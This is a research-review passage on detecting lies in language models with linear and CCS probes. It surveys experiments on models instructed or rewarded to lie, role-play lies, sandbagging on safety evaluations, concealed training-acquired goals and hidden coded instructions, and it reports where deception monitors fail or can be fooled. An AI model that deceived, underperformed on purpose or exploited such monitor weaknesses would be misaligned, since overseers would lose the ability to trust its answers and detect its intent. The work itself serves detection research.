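Experiments on lying models could test the third premise directly, but researchers would first need examples that are definitely lies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have no examples they can confidently call strategic deception, and show how apparent ones can have other explanations.

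A model may make a false statement because it is role-playing, which is not lying if it doesn't expect the reader to believe the statement. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described the agent's posture and steady gaze, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

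A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Models given MASK roles, by contrast, almost always returned to their usual identity when told to stop role-playing. The researchers concluded that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, Gemini's false claim was sincere, and a probe that classified it as true would be right about the belief, even though the dataset's labels would count that as an error. The same problem affects any test that measures a model's belief in one context and assumes the model still holds it in another.

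In other cases, the model may just be trying to follow its instructions. In an early version of one test, the prompt contained a question about viruses, a warning that the right answer would help the user make a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. A model that meant to deceive the user is unlikely to have volunteered this. Smith and colleagues note that other models might respond differently.

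Researchers considered looking instead for known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict the model's own belief, whatever the motive. These are easier to produce, and every lie in the traditional sense involves one. But researchers must still establish what the model believes. Finetuning a model to answer wrongly on a cue could leave its knowledge intact, or it could teach the model that the cue changes which answer is right. In the second case, a wrong answer such as Bob's 78 would not be a known falsehood.

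This standard is also harder to apply to role-play, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist may write what the character believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality. Many of the eight probes they tested did not reliably flag the falsehoods, particularly when the probes had to separate right from wrong answers given under the same persona.

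A model's written reasoning can be better evidence of what it believes, because the model sometimes writes down both the truth and its plan to conceal it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used such reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs of 13 models trained to lie, and checked that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. According to a summary of the paper, most existing models trained for such tests did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. The method is more likely to verify beliefs that appear in written reasoning, though, and a probe would be most useful when that reasoning doesn't reveal the lie.

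## Probes tested on models that lie on instruction or for reward

Several experiments have tested whether a probe still recovers the truth when a model lies because it was told to, because its role gives it a reason to, or because training rewarded it for lying. Nearly all of them used supervised probes. The main exception is *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), which tested CCS, among other methods, on lies told in role-play. The supervised results are still relevant to unsupervised probes because they show whether the truth remains readable in a lying model and what a probe may detect instead.

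### A model told to lie about simple facts

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told Meta's 80-layer LLaMA-2-70b-chat to lie about whether simple statements are true. They kept only statements that a smaller version of the model judged correctly with a probability above 0.85, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from ignorance. One prompt describes a deceitful AI that gives the wrong answer even when it knows the right one. Another tells the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, which is closer to relabelling than to lying.

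The researchers had to word their prompts carefully to make the model lie. It tended to answer "False" regardless of the statement, because it often put filler words before "True". They therefore started its reply for it with words such as "The statement is definitely". Accuracy was below 5% with the best lying prompts and over 95% with the best honest ones.

Campbell and colleagues trained a supervised probe on the output of each attention head, at the last position before the answer. When they trained probes under an honest prompt and tested them under a lying one, accuracy reached 90% for some heads in the early and middle layers. After about layer 23, it fell as low as 10% for many heads. In those later layers, probes trained on honest prompts pointed in nearly the opposite direction to probes trained on lying ones. They suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is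 true and then reverses that estimate in layers 19 to 23.

They checked this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Copying the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into a lying run raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Patching only 46 heads in those layers, 0.9% of the model's total, raised it to 83% on scientific statements. The researchers had chosen the heads using 50 of those statements. On five other topics, patching the same heads gave accuracies between 40% and 72%, while the unpatched lying model mostly stayed near 5%.

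Patching shows where honest and lying runs diverge, but it doesn't show that the lying model still represented the right answer, because the activations copied from honest runs may supply that answer themselves. The 90% accuracy of the early probes is better evidence that the model still represented it, because those probes read activations from the lying runs.

### CCS on lies told in a role

Bürger and colleagues began with a known weakness of truth probes, which is that a probe trained on affirmative statements often fails on negated ones. They explained it by describing a statement's activations approximately as

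activation ≈ topic average + τ × t_G + τ × p × t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. Along t_P, true and false swap places when the statement contains "not". If all the training statements are affirmative, p is always 1, so a probe can learn only from the sum t_G + t_P and cannot separate the two. On negated statements, the t_P term changes sign and the probe can fail.

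CCS can separate these directions without labels if each contrast pair consists of a statement and its negation, as it did here. For a true affirmative statement, the part of the activation that depends on truth is t_G + t_P. Its negation is false and has p = −1, so this part becomes −t_G + t_P. Only the sign of t_G changes, so the consistency loss favours t_G, because it rewards directions that put the two statements on opposite sides.

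The researchers trained each method on simple true and false statements, using activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They then tested it on statements about other topics and on replies the model wrote in role-play. The table gives percentage accuracies. The two-direction method fits a classifier to positions along two directions, t_G and one for negation. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation of false statements from that of true ones.

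| Method | Uses labels | Statements on new topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-direction method | Yes | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Difference of means | Yes | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 94.6 | 79 |
| CCS | No | 84.8 | 73 |

In one role-play, the model is an estate agent whose buyer asks about pests. One version of the prompt describes a house without pests, and the other describes a house with hidden termites and an agent who badly needs a sale. In the published examples, the agent tells the buyer in both versions that there is no problem, which is a lie only in the termite version. Bürger sorted the model's replies by hand, which left 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths.

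CCS carried over to these lies to some extent, since calling every reply truthful would have been right 53% of the time. This is the most direct published evidence that an unsupervised probe can identify a model's lies. But accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points across 100 training runs, so a single run could easily score near 60% or 85%, and someone without labels would struggle to tell which.

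The lack of labels explains only part of CCS's shortfall. Logistic regression had labels, but its accuracy still fell by about 16 points between the simple statements and the role-play replies, compared with about 12 points for CCS and less than two for the difference of means. How a method chooses its direction also seems to matter.

The test also somewhat favoured the probes. The researchers chose layer 12 because true and false statements differed most there, a comparison that requires labels. The prompt states that the house has termites, so the network only has to detect that the reply contradicts the prompt, not recall a fact from training. Most of the lies presumably came from prompts with an incentive to lie, so a direction that partly responds to that incentive would also have an advantage.

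### Probes for the instruction to deceive

Researchers can use a probe to look for signs that a model is trying to deceive, rather than for the truth. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The experimenters give the model two copies of a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", each presented as the model's own reply. The preceding instruction tells the model to pretend to be honest in one copy and deceptive in the other.

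The experimenters train a supervised probe to identify which instruction came before the statement. They leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. A high score therefore indicates possible deception but not what the right answer is.

Jayabahu reports that these probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in their training data. The tests included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. But Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play too.

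Natarajan and colleagues trained such probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT and tested them on ten datasets of the model's own replies. Probes trained with the original pair of instructions had an average AUROC of only 0.689. The researchers also wrote pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table compares the original pair with the best of these new pairs on five datasets.

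| Dataset | Original instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The worst result in this varied set, 0.374, comes from the honesty benchmark *MASK*, which also uses separate prompts to find out what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reported that larger models are more accurate on these questions but no more honest. The dataset has about 200 replies, so the standard error is roughly 0.04. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a ranking this far below 0.5.

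Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat a truthful reply as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. In one prompt, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The probe flagged the truthful reply as deceptive. A probe trained with an instruction to state the opposite of the truth classified the reply correctly.

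The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC among 2,000 probes, while the choice of layer accounted for 2.7%. The researchers chose the best specific wording for each dataset after seeing the results, so the last column shows what a well-chosen probe could achieve. Choosing it in advance would require knowing what kind of lie to expect. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset they were tested on reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Honest and deceptive replies were therefore easy to separate within a dataset, but the direction that separated them in one dataset did not reliably do so in others.

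An instruction can also become a substitute for the lie itself. Suppose a model lies in a share d_H of conversations after an honest instruction and in a share d_D after a deceptive one. If the two instructions are equally common, Jayabahu shows that the instruction correctly indicates whether the model lied in this share of cases:

½ × [(1 − d_H) + d_D]

With d_H = 0.05 and d_D = 0.85, this is 0.90, so a probe that detects only the instruction would look like a good lie detector. When Jayabahu inserted replies that said nothing true or false about the matter, his probes still distinguished the instructions. He also tested whether they could detect when a model disobeyed an instruction to deceive. Only two wordings of the instruction produced enough examples of both obeying and disobeying, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

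### A game that rewards lying

A model that has learned to lie because it was rewarded for lying is closer to the case that most concerns safety researchers. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied deception probes after reinforcement learning. Jayabahu reports that the average AUROC outside the probes' training domain fell to 0.376 across four models, although the models were never penalised for being detected during training. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261, so some were probably above 0.5.

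A reading below 0.5 could mean that training taught the models to hide the truth or stop representing it, but Jayabahu used his game with allies and rivals to show that it can have another cause. In the main version of the game, the user assigns a letter to each value of the secret bit, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with one letter. The letters change every time, so always choosing the same letter would not work.

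| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the original training procedure, the model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying to an ally. It earned 1.5 for lying to a rival and lost 2 for telling a rival the truth. With equal numbers of allies and rivals, a model that follows the game's rule averages 1.25 points. A model that lies to everyone still averages 0.25, which may be one reason only Gemma-2-9B learned the full rule under this procedure.

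The two right-hand columns of the table are identical for allies, so training a supervised probe only on allies leaves the same ambiguity as training one only on Alice's questions. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

For rivals, the labels for truth and the expected answer are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to one, as they do when Bob's answers are the opposite of the truth. An AUROC near 0 for truth is therefore the same result as an AUROC near 1 for the expected answer. A probe with no information about either label would score near 0.5.

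### Honest examples and mixed examples

The table gives AUROCs for supervised probes that predict the secret bit from each model's final layer in conversations with rivals. "Mixed examples" means conversations with both allies and rivals, labelled with the true bit.

| Model | Lies to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
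| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for lying | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded for lying | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to lie | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The Gemma figure of 0.006 is the average over three separately trained models (standard deviation 0.005). The probe trained on honest examples ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, although another probe could decode the bit perfectly from the same activations.

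Reversing the first probe's sign would correct its ranking for rivals but presumably ruin it for allies. Nor could the mixed probe work by combining the expected answer with the user's role. Suppose it computed

score = a × expected answer + b × role

Ranking allies correctly requires a > 0, because their bit equals the expected answer, while ranking rivals correctly requires a < 0. Changing b doesn't help, because the role is constant within each group. The mixed probe must therefore use something in the activations besides these two features.

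The last two models in the table learned to give every rival the same value, whatever the bit was. Their answers to rivals were wrong about half the time, and the probes trained on allies did not reverse. This would be expected if a reversed probe follows the answer the model is about to give, because these answers did not vary with the bit. Jayabahu had not published a direct test of whether such a probe follows the expected or the actual answer when the two differ.

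Testing probes on models instructed to lie could have been misleading if lying learned through reward training worked differently inside the network. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of lying seemed to differ sharply. But when Jayabahu compared reward-trained and instructed models from other families that were equally honest with allies and equally dishonest with rivals, the difference disappeared at the answer position. He treats this as a failure to reproduce the difference, not as proof that the two kinds of lying are the same inside the network.

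The comparison between probes also depends on whether they are retrained for each prompt, as with the scores of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. When two instructions produced nearly equal rates of lying, the retrained probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335, and the unchanged probe's by a median of 0.025. A change in a retrained probe's score may therefore come from a change in the probe rather than in what the model represents.

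### Limits of the secret-bit game

The mixed probes may be detecting a copy of the bit that the model retained from the prompt, although they also worked in the version where the model had to infer the bit. When Jayabahu trained a mixed probe on two wordings of the inference problem and tested it on two others, its AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 in the later layers.

This version did not reproduce the main result. None of three attempts at reward training taught a model to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals about a bit it had to infer. In a model that was only told to lie, the probe trained on allies fell to 0.374 at layer 40, a much weaker reversal than the near-complete one in the original game. Probes trained on stated bits also transferred poorly to inferred bits. One had an AUROC as low as 0.282, so it did not track truth in general.

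A probe's ability to read the bit also doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to Gemma's activations at several strengths, at most two of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

The mixed probes needed labelled lies, which a developer who has not yet caught a model lying would not have. All the main tests use one small game with single-letter answers, and Jayabahu says they do not show whether the earlier failures reported by Taufeeque and colleagues or by Natarajan and colleagues have the same cause.

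### What the game implies for a probe without labels

Jayabahu's probes were all supervised, and nobody appears to have tested CCS in his game. But we can extend his argument to a method without labels. A CCS contrast pair for a conversation would propose 1 in one version and 0 in the other. A perfect truth probe and a perfect probe for the expected answer would both give confident, consistent probabilities, as any yes-or-no feature can. The table shows what we could learn about the two probes from the training loss.

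| Training data | Loss for truth | Loss for expected answer | Can the loss favour truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies, unlabelled | 0 | 0 | No, the two are identical |
| Allies and rivals, unlabelled | 0 | 0 | No |
| Allies labelled, rivals unlabelled | 0 | 0 | No |
| Allies and rivals, all labelled | 0 | Above 0 | Yes |

Adding rivals makes the two features different, but without labels both still satisfy the loss equally well. The third row describes someone who can verify a model's honest answers and has many other conversations that nobody can check. Combining the supervised loss on the verified answers with the CCS loss on the unchecked conversations would not solve the problem, because the expected answer fits the labels for allies and is perfectly consistent for rivals.

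Which feature CCS found would then depend on how prominent each one was. In late layers it seems likely to find the expected answer, since even supervised probes trained on honest examples tended to follow that answer there. Earlier layers look safer, as they did in the quirky models, provided the network has already computed the truth by then. The usual practice of keeping whichever sign of the probe scores better would also hide a reversal, because it would turn an AUROC of 0.006 into 0.994.

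A researcher could also constrain the probe without knowing the right answers, by writing each question for both an ally and a rival and penalising the probe if its answer depends on the user's role. In Jayabahu's game, this would rule out a probe that tracks the expected answer, because that answer changes with the user's role while the secret bit stays the same. But the researcher would need to know which features of a prompt make the model lie, and the probe could still track other features that are the same in both forms, such as what most people believe.

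### Accuracy by type of lie

Larger tests compare several kinds of lies. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) collects lies that models themselves produced and sorts them by what each lie is about and why the model told it. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested seven kinds of supervised probe on four of its datasets, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression at two depths. The last column gives the AUROC for a probe trained on half of the same dataset and tested on the other half.

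| Type of lie | One fifth of the way through | Two thirds of the way through | Trained on the same dataset, two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a false claim about the model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

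The probe did best when the prompt explicitly told the model to convince the user of something false, as Natarajan and colleagues also found. It did worst when the model denied having dangerous knowledge, possibly because an honest reply in that dataset admits such knowledge, and the probe might score that admission as more deceptive than a plain denial. Bürger's two-direction approach did little better on that dataset, at 0.15 in the deeper layer.

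The near-perfect scores in the last column show that the activations often contained a usable difference between lies and honest replies. But the probe in that column used activations taken after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive, with the answer "No" already filled in. The comparison therefore varies both the position of the activations and the training data. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on other lies, using activations from the same position, it scored no higher than 0.55 on any of the four datasets.

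The share of lies a probe catches can also be misleading. Two thirds of the way through the model's layers, logistic regression flagged 76% of the wrong answers to dangerous questions, but its AUROC was 0.31, so it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than wrong ones. It flagged almost none of the denials of dangerous knowledge.

### Probes compared with asking the model

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compared probes with simpler methods in five settings where Claude models say things they appear to know are false. One model answers wrongly when the user seems to intend harm. Another follows a hidden instruction written in code and denies it, and a third conceals a goal it acquired in training. The detectors could be trained on unrelated labelled data but not on labelled examples of the lies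 they were tested on.

The researchers first tried to reproduce the results of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained supervised probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested them on role-play. With settings close to the original, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.696, compared with the 0.964 originally reported on Llama 3.3 70B. Using only the last token raised the best AUROC to 0.816. The researchers did not pursue the probes further after they also did poorly on the model with the hidden goal.

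Asking the model whether a transcript of its own reply contained a false statement gave an average AUROC of 0.82 across the five settings. Training the model to be honest on unrelated examples, then asking it with a prompt that encouraged honesty, raised this to 0.88. A later test published by Anthropic found that finetuned lie detectors sometimes barely beat detectors that relied on a prompt, and that larger models with a prompt often beat both.

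These results make asking the model a strong alternative to probing, but it works only if the model answers the second question honestly. Wang and colleagues note that their models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies when asked about them elsewhere. Asking might fail with a model that had learned to do both, and reading its activations would be most valuable in that case.

A finding by Wang and colleagues suggests a different use for methods that need no labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features without using labels for what the features mean. One feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 responded to correct multiple-choice answers, and a detector built on it was perfectly accurate in the setting where the user seems to intend harm. The researchers still had to recognise that this feature suited that setting, which required knowing what kind of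 lie to look for.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results for probes on models trained to sabotage or deceive. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and used a probe trained for that model to score the follow-up. In one set of tests, the probe's AUROC was below 0.8 for only one model. This model had learned to underperform at mathematics, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when a trigger appeared in the previous turn.

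Good and bad probe scores on models that lie on instruction or for reward are both hard to interpret unless the models believe the opposite of what they say. In a post, Cooney and colleagues report that they checked seven families of openly available models trained to lie or conceal something, and found only limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them.
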